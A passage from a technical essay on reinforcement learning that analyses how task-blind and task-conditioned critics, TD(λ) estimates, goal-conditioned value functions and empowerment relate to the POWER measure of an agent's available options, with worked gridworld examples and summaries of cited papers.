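Suppose the environment also has a passage that leads only to the corridor, and agents enter it equally often in all four tasks, say because an experimenter puts them there. Half of the corridor's visits now come from the passage and half from agents that chose the corridor because they were in task 1. Agents from the passage earn 0.25 on average and the others earn 1, so both methods score the corridor at 0.625.

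The two methods give different values for the passage. An agent that starts there finds the reward one time in four, so averaging full returns gives 0.25. TD(0) gives 0.625 because it uses the corridor's score as its target, and that score also counts the successes of agents that came to the corridor for a good reason.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the usual trade-off between the two methods. Full returns are right on average but noisy, because they include the effects of every random event until the end of the episode. TD(0) is less noisy but biased, because it relies on the agent's current estimates, and the bias shrinks as those estimates improve. With a hidden task, however, further training won't remove the bias at the passage, because the corridor's estimate of 0.625 is already its correct mean.

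Many systems use TD(λ), which blends targets computed over different numbers of steps. Setting λ = 0 gives TD(0), and λ = 1 gives full returns. In the passage, TD(λ) converges on 0.625 − 0.375λ, which is about 0.27 at λ = 0.95, compared with 0.25 for full returns. This error is small, but it grows with the length of the corridor. With ten corridor squares instead of one, the critic would value the passage at about 0.40.

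The two methods can agree even when the task is hidden. In the original environment with 20% random first moves, both give the start state a value of 0.925. All agents reach the corridor from the start state, so the mix of tasks in the corridor is the right one for predicting their outcomes. The methods start to disagree when states with different task mixes lead to the same next state.

Allen and colleagues explain that in such cases TD(0) computes scores that are correct for a different environment, the "effective MDP", which redraws the hidden variable from P(k | s) at every step. An agent walking from the passage into the corridor would have its task redrawn on arrival, with a 62.5% chance of getting task 1. Their example is a T-shaped maze where the colour of the first square shows which way to turn at the far end, and the squares in between look alike. In the effective MDP, going up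 at the junction reaches the goal exactly half the time, whatever the first colour was.

They call the gap between two TD(λ) estimates the λ-discrepancy and propose it as a test for hidden variables. The gap is zero whenever the agent observes the full state. They prove that if any policy based on current observations produces a gap, almost all such policies do. But the test can miss hidden variables. In an environment they built to show this, the agent must compare two colours it saw earlier, but every observation has an average return of zero, so the estimates agree under every policy. Agreement between TD(0) and full returns is therefore weak evidence that a critic has all the information it needs.

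Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, bound the size of this kind of error. They compare a critic that also sees the true state during training with one that sees only the agent's summary of the past. The bounds for both critics share three error terms. The second critic's bound has a fourth, the aliasing term, which grows with the difference between what the full history implies about the true state and what the summary implies.

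For an agent arriving from the passage, the probability of task 1 is 0.25 given its history, but 0.625 given only that it is in the corridor. By the paper's measure, the two sets of probabilities differ by 0.375, which is also the size of TD(0)'s error in the passage.

The theorem covers critics that are linear in fixed features and compares upper limits on error, so it gives a reason to expect extra information to help but doesn't show that it always does. Lambrechts and colleagues note that another error term, in the policy update, may get worse. According to *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), later work extends this theory from the full state to arbitrary extra information about it, which seems to include a task label. A detailed justification is still missing for agents that learn a model of their environment.

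### What trained networks do

Allen and colleagues also tested their idea on trained networks. They gave an agent with memory two value outputs with different settings of λ, and penalised the difference between them. Over 30 runs per environment, this agent learned faster and scored higher than the same kind of agent without the penalty, in Battleship, a version of PacMan with a limited view, and two sizes of a rock-collecting task. In the larger rock task, the ordinary agents quickly learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never did better. So the difference between the two outputs is large enough in practice to be a useful training signal. In these tasks, though, the hidden variables were things like ship positions, and the reward function did not vary.

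Experiments with many tasks usually tell the network which task it is in. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026), for example, adds a vector to the state that is all zeros except for a 1 marking the current task. Even without such a label, the critic may be able to infer the task from the observations.

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels. The critic received no level number. Two levels of the game Ninja open with equivalent views, apart from the background, but the agent needed 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other. Each gives a reward of 10 at the end, so the discounted value at the opening is higher in the shorter level. After training on 200 levels, the critic scored the shorter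 level's opening higher. Nothing in the opening view shows how long a level is, and they conclude that the network had learned to recognise individual levels from features such as the background. P(k | s) was then concentrated on a single level.

They then trained agents on up to 10,000 levels. In the three games for which they report it, the critic's scores for the openings of the same 200 levels generally moved closer together as the number of training levels grew. In most of the 16 games, the critic's final squared error went up. Both results are what the formula predicts for a critic that is losing the ability to tell levels apart. It falls back on the mean, and the differences between levels remain as error. (In the corridor with an even mix of tasks, a critic that knew the task would have no error, while a blind one would be left with a mean squared error of 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19.)

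Of these measurements, this one is closest to the derivation, but it does not test it. Ten thousand levels are also harder for a network of fixed size to fit, which could raise the error by itself. The levels differ in layout as well as in reward location, so the first condition fails and the averaged scores are not POWER.

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) compared critics with and without task labels more directly in an earlier paper, *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*. They trained one agent on 57 Atari games without telling the policy which game it was playing. Giving the critic a separate output for each game worked slightly worse than using a single shared output. The agent's median score rose from about 60% of human level to about 110% only when they also rescaled each game's returns to a common range. One likely reason the separate outputs did not help on their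 own is that the shared critic could already identify the game from the frame.

The benefit of rescaling points to another weakness of the mean as a measure of options. If room 1 gives a reward of 100 in its task, the other rooms give 1 in theirs, and all tasks are equally common, the corridor is worth 25 and the hub 25.75. The hub serves four tasks and the corridor one, but their values differ by only 3%. POWER has the same weakness, because it also averages rewards in their raw units.

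### Agents that work out the task as they go

Some agents are not told their task and have to work it out during the episode. In *AMAGO-2*, Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024) trained such agents on mixtures of robot tasks and games without using task labels. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes the observations, actions and rewards so far, and the actor and critic both use its output. Such a critic averages over the tasks that fit the history, so its estimates become more specific to the actual task as the episode goes on.

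A critic can infer its task very quickly. Grigsby and colleagues point out that one look at the objects on a table may be enough to tell a door-opening task from a pick-and-place task. In preliminary tests on the Meta-World robot tasks, *AMAGO* (2023), the predecessor of their system, could often identify the task from a short history. Such critics may be close to task-conditioned for most of an episode.

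Grigsby and colleagues handle games with very different reward sizes by compressing returns with a roughly logarithmic function and training the critic to sort them into bins. This improved results in several of their mixtures, but it may also change what the critic averages. If a program averages the compressed returns before undoing the compression, the example with a reward of 100 gives about 4.3 for the hub and 2.2 for the corridor. The hub again scores clearly higher, but the scores are no longer mean returns.

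An agent that learns the task as it acts can earn an option premium without being told what the task is. Suppose the reward is 1 again, but the agent can leave an empty room and return to the hub, which takes two steps. With no information at the start, it tries the rooms one by one, and is equally likely to find the reward on the first, second, third or fourth try. With γ = 0.9, the hub is therefore worth (1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + 0.531)/4 ≈ 0.75. The corridor is still worth 0.25 if the agent can't go back through it.

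A critic with access to the history would raise the hub's value to 0.82 after one empty room, 0.91 after two and 1 after three. The hub has four doors throughout. Its value rises because fewer rooms could still hold the reward, so the agent knows more about where to go.

A critic whose only input is the agent's location can't make these distinctions. Suppose a sign shows which room has the reward and, as before, the episode ends when the agent opens its first door from the hub. The hub is worth 1 if the agent has read the sign and 0.25 if it hasn't. If the agent has read the sign on half of its visits to the hub, a location-only critic values the hub at 0.625, which is too low for those visits and too high for the rest.

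Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, prove that such a critic is generally biased when the agent acts on its history. They also show that the critic's target may not be well defined, because the probability that an agent in a given state has a particular history depends on how much time has passed. In practice, the target can keep changing with the latest batch of training data. Weighting histories by discounted visits, as in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, makes the target well defined, but the critic is still biased. Baisero and Amato instead give the critic both the state and the history. In their experiments on tasks that require gathering and remembering information, agents trained this way found better policies, learned faster, or both, compared with agents whose critics received only the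 state or only the history.

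## A critic that is told its task or goal

A task-conditioned critic can score the same state differently for each task. For example, it can score the corridor at 1 when room 1 has the reward and at 0 when another room does. On any single task, the hub's extra doors add no value, because the agent needs only one door. Averaged over tasks, though, the critic's scores do favour the hub. A network that is too small to distinguish its tasks, or that receives an unfamiliar goal, might therefore produce scores closer to this average and favour states with many options.

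### One network for many goals

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, traces the idea of training one agent for many goals to Kaelbling's work in 1993. In 2002 Foster and Dayan looked for structure shared by the value functions of different goals, and built each function from a common set of learned fragments. Horde, which Sutton and others introduced in 2011, kept a separate value function, called a demon, for each goal and trained them all on the same stream of experience. This works because TD learning can update the value for one goal using moves the agent made while pursuing another. A step from the corridor into room 1 gives a reward of 1 in task 1 and 0 in the other three tasks, so that one step can update the corridor's value for all four tasks.

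Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, replaced the separate functions with a single one that takes both a state s and a goal g:

$$V(s,g;\theta) \approx V^*_g(s)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and the target is the optimal value of s when g is the goal. In most of the experiments, the goals are themselves states. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and there are no other rewards. If the environment is deterministic, a state d steps from the goal has a value of γ to the power d − 1. At γ = 0.9, this is 1 for a neighbouring state and 0.66 for a state five steps away. The value depends on how soon the agent can reach the goal, regardless of where else it could have gone.

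The training targets came from three sources. In the simplest experiments, the researchers supplied the true optimal values for some pairs of states and goals and tested the network on the rest. For the game Ms. Pac-Man, they trained a Horde of 150 demons, each with the goal of eating one pellet. A network trained on 29 of them then produced value maps for five other pellets that resembled the maps from those pellets' demons. Finally, they let the network bootstrap from its own estimates. This training tended to be unstable and did not reach optimal behaviour, but the network generalised well once training covered about a quarter of the possible pairs.

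Their preferred design splits the critic into a state part and a goal part:

$$V(s,g) \approx \phi(s)\cdot\psi(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i(s)\,\psi_i(g)$$

One network turns the state into n numbers, and another does the same for the goal. The critic multiplies the two sets of numbers in pairs and adds up the products to estimate the value. To train it, Schaul and colleagues put the known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They found the n numbers for each row and each column that best reproduced the table, then trained the two networks to output those numbers. This was about ten times faster than training the whole critic directly.

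The number n, called the rank, limits how well the critic can distinguish between goals. At rank one, each state has a single number, and the goal can only scale it. If the scaling is always positive, the critic orders the states the same way for every goal.

### World value functions

*World Value Functions* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2022) describes a goal-conditioned critic and proves results about its optimal version. The agent learns in an ordinary task, but it also picks its own goal from the states where episodes have ended. It gets the task's usual reward, except that it receives a large penalty if the episode ends anywhere other than at the chosen goal. The critic learns from this what each possible ending is worth in the current task.

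In task 1, an optimal critic of this kind gives the hub a score of 1 for ending in room 1 and 0 for each of the other rooms, which the agent can reach but which give no reward. It gives the corridor a score of 1 for room 1 and the penalty for the other three, because an agent in the corridor cannot end up there. Its scores therefore show every room the agent can reach from each state. But to act in the task, the agent takes the highest score over goals, which is 1 in both places, so the hub gets no credit for its extra options.

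The proofs assume a deterministic environment. They show that the critic's highest score over goals equals the task's optimal value, and that the critic encodes how to reach every reachable goal. If a new task changes only the rewards for ending an episode, the agent can compute that task's optimal values and policy from those rewards without further learning. Taking the larger of two critics' scores gives the exact critic for a task that accepts either goal, and taking the smaller gives the exact critic for a task that requires both conditions.

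A single optimal critic is therefore enough to calculate average optimal value. With independent uniform final rewards and no discounting, this average is 4/5 at the hub and 1/2 in the corridor.

Trained critics are less reliable. In a grid of four rooms, Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried to infer the effects of the agent's moves from the critic's learned scores. Some of the inferred effects were wrong because the critic was not close to optimal for every state and goal. Restricting the calculation to nearby cells still gave usable results.

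Chance can still make spare options useful within one task. Suppose rooms 1 and 2 both give a reward of 1, each door jams 20% of the time, and an agent at the hub can try a second door if the first one jams. The hub is then worth 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 and the corridor 0.8. An accurate task-conditioned critic should value the hub more highly because of the second door, but it should not add value for a door that never helps with the given task.

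### The shared part and the remainder

The scores of any task-conditioned critic split into an average over tasks and whatever is left:

$$V(s,k) = \bar V(s) + D(s,k), \qquad \bar V(s) = \sum_k P(k)\,V(s,k)$$

V̄ is the shared part, and D is the task-specific remainder, which averages to zero over the tasks at every state. Unlike the average a task-blind critic learns, V̄ uses the same mix of tasks at every state, because whoever does the averaging chooses the weights. The corridor's shared part is 0.25 even if agents choose it only in task 1, provided the critic is also accurate about the corridor in the other tasks. Under the conditions derived for the task-blind critic, the shared part matches POWER for an imperfect agent, up to a change of scale.

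The two parts can disagree about which state is better. Suppose the corridor is a shortcut: room 1 is one step from the corridor, while every room is two steps from the hub. With γ = 0.9 and four equally common tasks, the values are:

| | Hub, task 1 | Corridor, task 1 | Hub, tasks 2–4 | Corridor, tasks 2–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Shared part | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
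| Remainder | 0 | +0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Best rank-one fit | 1.11 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

In task 1 the corridor is the better place to be, yet the shared part puts the hub far ahead.

This split is only arithmetic, and it applies even to a critic whose network computes nothing like an average. The fallback hypothesis is that the network itself learns the shared part more reliably than the remainder, so its scores move toward the shared part when its capacity is limited or the goal is unfamiliar. If a critic's scores include only a fraction c of the remainder, it scores the corridor in task 1 at 0.25 + 0.75c and the hub at 0.9. The hub scores higher whenever c is below about 0.87, so losing a seventh of the remainder would be enough for the critic to rank the option-rich hub above the corridor, even though the hub is the worse choice in that task.

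The last row of the table shows the effect of limited capacity. It gives the rank-one critic with the smallest squared error over all eight state-task pairs. That critic ranks the hub first in every task, including task 1.

But this result depends on the training data. Suppose the data cover the hub in all four tasks but the corridor only in task 1. A rank-one critic can match all five known values exactly only by scoring the corridor at 1 in every task. It then ranks the corridor first in every task, although the corridor is worthless in the other three. So a weak critic relies on whatever its training data have in common, and that favours the hub only if the data cover the states and tasks fairly evenly. Hindsight learning, which replays an old episode as if the agent had been pursuing a different goal, would supply the corridor's three missing values.

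There is even less reason to expect a critic to fall back on an average score when the goal is unfamiliar. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019) point out in *Universal Successor Features Approximators* that a critic that is told its goal generalises to new tasks through the network's ability to interpolate. A goal whose description lies between familiar ones may get something like a blend of their scores, but nothing in the training requires the score to resemble an average when the goal is far outside the familiar range.

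### What the small grids show

Turner and colleagues interpret the regularities that Schaul and colleagues found as "suggesting that some states are valuable for many different reward functions", meaning powerful states.

Regularity alone doesn't show this. For example, an agent could be in one of two sealed rooms of equal size, able to reach any cell in its own room immediately but none in the other. Two numbers per state reproduce the full table of values, so the table is extremely regular. But each state is valuable for exactly half of the goals, so no state has more power than any other.

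A more specific result supports the remark better. Schaul and colleagues reduced the values in a grid of four connected rooms to three numbers per state. The first number seemed to separate the inside of the rooms from their corners, and the other two together seemed to identify the room. The first looks much like a shared part, and its split between central cells and corners agrees with the POWER maps that Harris computed for similar grids.

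The result is still weak evidence about options. Every cell in a connected grid can reach every other cell, so the first number can't reflect how many outcomes are available. It probably reflects how quickly the agent can get to a typical goal. We should also expect some shared factor in any environment, because when all the values in such a table are positive, the best rank-one fit gives every state and every goal a positive number. The result supports Turner and colleagues' remark for central cells in one small environment where each reward function gives reward in a single cell.

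The same experiments offer some evidence against the fallback hypothesis. As the rank increased, the policy became optimal while the critic's values were still noticeably wrong. Evidently, a critic that is too small to get the values right can still keep enough of the remainder to guide the agent correctly for each goal.

Schaul and colleagues also trained a critic on goals in three of the rooms and tested it on goals in the fourth. The resulting policy scored 24% (± 8 points), where random behaviour scores 0% and optimal behaviour 100%. A critic that had kept only the shared part would favour the same actions for every goal, so a policy well above random suggests that some goal-specific information carried over. The design made this easier, since states and goals shared features and the critic had already seen the fourth room's cells as states. The shortfall from optimal could be due to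 drift toward central cells or ordinary error, and we can't tell which from the policy score.

Training a critic to predict value can also remove information about the goal, which matters especially at states with many options. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) examines critics that compress the goal into a short code, and finds that a code good enough for predicting value often lacks what the agent needs to choose an action. The hub is an extreme case. Its value is 0.9 in all four tasks, so a code that predicts value there need not carry any information about the task, even though the right door depends entirely on the task. A critic that scores actions as well as states would be more likely to retain this information, because each door has a different value in each task.

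### Critics trained on hundreds of tasks

The largest recent critics work in much more complex settings than these grids. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) describes an agent called Newt, trained on 200 simulated tasks from ten domains, including walking, handling objects, mazes and Atari games. Each task comes with a written instruction, which a fixed language encoder turns into 512 numbers. The critic receives these numbers along with a compressed state and a proposed action, and learns by one-step TD. Newt also learns to predict the effects of its actions, and uses the critic to score the end of each short plan it considers.

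With instructions, Newt reached an average normalised score of 0.438 after 100 million steps, compared with 0.371 without them. Instructions helped most where the observations do not reveal the task, as in RoboDesk, whose six desktop robot tasks share one kind of observation.

Hansen and colleagues also tested Newt on unfamiliar objects. In pushing tasks, it succeeded 0.3% of the time when the instruction correctly named the new object, and 21% of the time when the instruction wrongly said "cube", a word from training. In tasks that involved picking up an object, it succeeded 10.5% of the time with the correct name and 0% with "cube". If unfamiliar instructions made the agent fall back on behaviour that suits most tasks, the change of wording would probably have had more similar effects on the two kinds of task. But success rates depend on the planner and the policy as well as the critic,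 so this is only indirect evidence about the critic's scores.

Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same family of tasks to test a simpler agent, MR.Q, which does no planning. Its two critics score a learned summary of the state and the task. The agent learns this summary partly by predicting the next summary, the reward and whether the episode will end. On 200 tasks, MR.Q led Newt early on, 0.11 to 0.08 after 2 million steps, and the two finished at similar levels. On 28 tasks held out from training, MR.Q scored 0.13 to Newt's 0.09 before any further training, and 0.62 to 0.55 after 200,000 more steps on each task.

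Their analysis of the network's features bears on the capacity half of the hypothesis. In MR.Q, features from different tasks formed well-separated groups, and capturing 95% of their variation took 89 dimensions in one set of 12 tasks and 66 in another set of 6. When the researchers removed the encoder and its predictive training, these figures fell to 21 and 15, many of the critic's units went inactive, and its value errors rose. A critic might lose its task-specific remainder in a collapse like this. Yet the reduced agent still did at least as well as Newt in all four domains they compared, so it must have kept much of what it needed to tell the tasks apart.

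Nauman and colleagues, whose critics identify each task by a learned embedding, report two results that fit the hypothesis better. Updates for different tasks conflicted less often in larger critics, which suggests that tasks do interfere with each other in small ones. They also trained a simulated hand to manipulate 85 shapes, froze the networks and tested them on 29 new objects, using the embedding of a randomly chosen training shape. Performance was still satisfactory, and success rose above 90% after the agent used 300 steps of experience to pick the best training embedding. Using the wrong embedding did little harm, as one would expect if the networks relied mostly on what the tasks have in common. But the tasks are so similar that the correct values may hardly differ between objects.

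In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for real robots, built on a 670-million-parameter language model. From camera images and a written command, it predicts how many steps remain until the robot succeeds, sorting the answer into 201 bins. They trained it on full observed returns instead of TD targets, first on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, and then on each target task. The policy learns from all the recorded actions, along with a label for each showing whether the critic rated it as an improvement. On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, the method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The published value curves fall when the robot makes a mistake and rise as it makes progress, but they cover only selected episodes.

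In their main analyses, none of these groups compares the critic's scores for states with many reachable outcomes to its scores for states with few. They measure returns, success rates, training errors and the structure of features, all of which could look the same whether or not the critic tends to give higher scores to states with many options.

A direct test looks feasible for Newt, because Hansen and colleagues have released more than 200 trained checkpoints. The test would compare two states that are equally far from success on the named task and differ only in how many other tasks remain possible. If the fallback hypothesis is right, the critic will score the more flexible state higher, and the difference will be larger in smaller critics and under unfamiliar instructions. RoboDesk would be a sensible place to try this, since its tasks share one desk. An average over all 200 tasks would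 mean little, because a walking robot's state has no value in an Atari game. Averaging is also complicated for the robot critic, because Amin and colleagues rescale its predictions by the longest episode of each task. A lost step therefore lowers the score more in a short task than in a long one, and a plain average over tasks would give the short tasks extra weight.

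## Empowerment: measuring options in bits

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent later observes, and it depends only on that influence. A researcher can calculate it before anyone has chosen a task or reward function, whereas POWER needs a set of reward functions and the shared part of a task-conditioned critic needs a set of tasks. This makes empowerment a tempting standard to compare learned values against.

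### Actions as a message

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) was inspired by board games such as Othello, where players do better on average if they keep many moves available. Counting moves doesn't work in general, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results. The paper therefore treats the agent's actions as a message and its later sensor reading as the signal received.

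Mutual information is the average amount that the received signal tells us about the message. Suppose an agent at the hub picks each of four doors equally often, and each door leads to its own room. Seeing which room the agent ends up in settles which door it picked, which is worth 2 bits, as much as the answers to two yes-or-no questions. If the agent always picks door 1, the room tells us nothing new, and the mutual information is zero. It is also zero if every door leads to a random room. In symbols,

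$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

Here A is the action, S is the outcome, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes this as combining variety and controllability. H(S) is high when many different outcomes occur, and H(S | A) is low when the action determines the outcome.

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing messages can produce. The hub's capacity is 2 bits even if the agent there always picks door 1. Two doors that always lead to the right room give a capacity of 1 bit, but if each leads to the wrong room one time in ten, the capacity falls to 0.53 bits.

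Klyubin and colleagues define n-step empowerment as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions to the sensor reading at the end:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n \mid S_0 = s)$$

It is zero when nothing the agent does affects what it will observe.

### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world, the actions determine the outcome, so H(S | A) is zero and empowerment is the largest possible value of H(S), the variety of outcomes. H(S) is largest when every reachable state is equally likely, which the agent can achieve by choosing one action sequence for each reachable state and picking among them with equal probability. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can be in after n steps.

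In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues apply this to an endless grid where the agent can stay put or move in four directions. After five steps it can be in any of 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits. A fixed box blocks some paths and lowers empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent also controls where the box ends up. But being able to push the box doesn't increase empowerment if the agent's sensor doesn't register the box.

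They also mapped ten-step empowerment in a maze of 100 cells. It ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and was generally higher in cells with a short average distance to the rest of the maze. Harris's maze maps show a similar pattern in POWER for a far-sighted agent.

However, the two measures grow very differently. Suppose a state leads to n rooms, each one step away, and the agent can stay in whichever it picks. The table shows POWER for independent uniform rewards and for tasks that each give a reward of 1 in exactly one of 1,024 rooms.

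| Rooms within reach | Empowerment | POWER, uniform rewards | POWER, one paying room in 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.667 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.800 | 0.004 |
| 32 | 5 bits | 0.970 | 0.031 |
| 512 | 9 bits | 0.998 | 0.500 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Doubling the number of rooms always adds one bit of empowerment, but its effect on POWER depends on the reward distribution. Going from 512 to 1,024 rooms adds only 0.001 to POWER when each room's reward is drawn from a uniform distribution, but it adds half of the total when only one room has a reward.

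All three columns rank the states in the same order, so a critic's scores could have a perfect rank correlation with empowerment here without measuring bits. The measures differ only in how much they increase from one state to the next.

### The horizon and the path

Turner and colleagues object that n is an arbitrary choice with no connection to the agent's discount rate. The choice matters in the worked example, where an agent that starts in the left state is in room C or D after any odd number of steps and back in the left state after any even number. The left state's empowerment is therefore 1 bit for odd n and 0 for even n, and it does not converge as n grows.

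The choice of horizon n can also reverse a ranking. A state with ten forced steps before a choice of ten rooms has zero empowerment at every horizon up to 10 and 3.32 bits at a horizon of 11. A state with two rooms one step away has 1 bit at every horizon. POWER at γ = 0.9 accounts for the delay and gives the two states similar values.

Empowerment can also fail to distinguish between states when the horizon is very long. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, found that 32-step empowerment was almost the same everywhere in their gridworld, because the agent could get from nearly any cell to any other in that time. They instead add up the empowerment at every horizon, giving longer horizons less weight. Agents first trained to maximize this sum then learned specific tasks faster.

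Turner and colleagues also object that n-step empowerment ignores everything before the final state. Suppose an agent passes through one of two rooms on its first step and settles in one of two further rooms on its second. In one environment the first choice fixes the second, while in another the agent makes both choices freely. In both environments the agent can be in either of two rooms after any given number of steps, so it has 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon. But if rewards are placed in one of the first rooms and in the final room it doesn't lead to in the linked environment, only the agent with two free choices can collect both. With γ = 0.5 and each room's reward drawn independently from a uniform distribution on [0, 1], POWER is 0.667 for free choices and 0.617 for linked ones.

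They concede that measuring the capacity between the agent's actions and the whole path might repair empowerment for paths that fixed policies produce. Klyubin and colleagues noted in 2005 that a sequence of sensor readings could replace the final one. In the two-room example, measuring the whole path gives 2 bits when the choices are free and 1 bit when they are linked.

The restriction to fixed policies matters a great deal. If the agent can choose again on each visit, the left state offers 32 different paths over ten steps, or 5 bits. The right state offers only 1 bit, because the agent chooses once and then stays.

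Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, tie the horizon to the discount rate. Their agent stops at a random time, with a chance of 1 − γ at each step, and they measure how much its behaviour can determine where it stops. Applied to the worked example, the different versions give the following figures:

| Measure | Dead end | Left state | Right state |
|---|---|---|---|
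| Final state, odd number of steps | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Final state, even number of steps | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whole path over ten steps, fresh choice each time | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Whole path, one fixed move per state | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum over all horizons, weight 0.9 per step | 0 | 5.26 | 10 |
| Random stopping time, γ = 0.9 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| POWER, γ = 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.588 | 0.667 |

The discounted sum and the random stopping time rank all three states in the same order as POWER. One version of empowerment places the left state far above the right, so a claim that a learned value tracks empowerment means little unless it specifies the version.

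### What a state allows and what an agent's skills achieve

The capacity of a state measures what some agent could do there, whether or not the present agent knows how. Ji and colleagues call this "potential empowerment", and they use "effective empowerment" for the information that a given set of skills actually carries. A skill here is a labeled policy, so picking a label commits the agent to one way of behaving.

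Suppose an agent at the hub has learned four skills. If all four lead to room 1, its effective empowerment is zero. If two lead to room 1 and two to room 2, its effective empowerment is 1 bit. The hub's potential empowerment is 2 bits in both cases (counting only where the agent ends up after its move). Potential empowerment relates to effective empowerment much as ordinary POWER relates to POWER for an imperfect agent.

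Potential empowerment is hard to estimate outside small environments. In a deterministic environment, counting the reachable states is enough. When outcomes are partly random, researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the probabilities of the agent's actions until the mutual information between actions and outcomes stops rising. This requires the probability of each outcome given each action.

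Ji and colleagues consider whole policies instead of action sequences. Even a small grid has too many policies to list, so they draw 500 or 1,000 random reward functions for each starting state and find an optimal policy for each. They then use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find the most informative mix of these policies. This can underestimate empowerment but not overestimate it, since the sample may miss useful policies. Computing POWER starts in much the same way, but the last step averages the returns instead of measuring how easily the outcomes can be told apart.

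Effective empowerment is easier to estimate because it requires only samples of behaviour. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes training a network to guess an agent's action from the states before and after it. The more probability the network gives the action taken, compared with the probability the policy gave it in advance, the more information the action carried. The average information gain is a lower bound on the policy's effective empowerment, which is itself a lower bound on potential empowerment. According to Ji and colleagues, many methods now maximise effective empowerment in large, continuous environments, but they know of none that maximises potential empowerment there.

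### Empowerment as a radius

People have long suspected that states with high empowerment are central in some sense. Ji and colleagues make this precise. For a fixed starting state s, each policy gives a probability distribution over stopping states. Together, these distributions form the set of reachable futures, P(s).

Now look for a single distribution q that is as close as possible to all of them. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D(p ‖ q), which is the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes from p with a code designed for q. Potential empowerment equals the distance from the best q to the furthest reachable future:

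$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \min_q \max_{p \in P(s)} D(p \,\|\, q)$$

If we again count only the rooms, each door at the hub gives a distribution with all its weight on one room. The best q spreads its weight evenly over the four rooms, so each door's distribution is log₂ 4 = 2 bits away from it. Any other q would give some room less than a quarter of the weight, and that room's distribution would be more than 2 bits away. Empowerment is thus the radius of the set of reachable futures, with the best q at the centre, and the most informative skills all lie at that distance from q.

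The same quantity also measures time saved. An agent that restarts from the hub and picks a skill at random each time needs four tries on average to reach room 3, while an agent that picks the right skill needs one. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio, 4, is 2 bits.

This kind of centre doesn't have to be the middle of a map. In a five-by-five grid with walls, Ji and colleagues placed a key at the top of a hallway and made parts of the grid accessible only to an agent carrying it. They then trained an agent with Q-learning, a TD method that learns the value of each action, and used the empowerment of each state as the reward. The agent started at the bottom of the hallway, went to the key, picked it up and moved to the middle of the grid. In an open grid with no key, it went to the middle.

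An agent without the key can still fetch it, so holding the key only saves a trip. At the experiment's discount rate of 0.99, the agent stops after about 100 steps on average, and the trip takes only a few. The advantage of holding the key, in bits, is therefore probably small, though it was enough to guide the trained policy.

They also used a wall with a narrow opening to divide an eight-by-eight grid. At γ = 0.5, empowerment was highest at the opening and in the middle of each half. At γ = 0.95, it peaked only at the opening, a shift much like the one in the POWER maps.

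### How many bits guarantee how much reward

None of this yet says that an empowered agent will do well on a task. To connect the two, Ji and colleagues let the agent learn its skills first, then draw a random reward function r and let the agent pick the skill z with the highest expected reward at its stopping state S₊. The average result is

$$J(s) = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_z \mathbb{E}[\,r(S_+) \mid z\,]\Big] \;\ge\; \frac{I(Z;S_+)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.8$$

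Information here is in natural units (nats), so the guarantee converts to about 0.34 of reward per bit. J has the same form as average optimal value. Rewards in the theorem average zero, so an agent with a single skill has J = 0, and J therefore equals the option premium.

The proof uses the fact that, for any reward drawn, the best skill does at least as well as both an arbitrary skill and the average over all skills. The expected gain grows with the distance between the arbitrary skill's future and the average future. Skills can carry a lot of information only if their futures lie far from that average, so skills that carry a lot of information must produce a sizeable expected gain.

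The theorem assumes a finite number of states, with each state's reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. In the standard case, the variance equals the number of states, so that splitting every state into two copies leaves the returns unchanged. The agent must know the reward function and each skill's return under it, and it can only choose among its existing skills.

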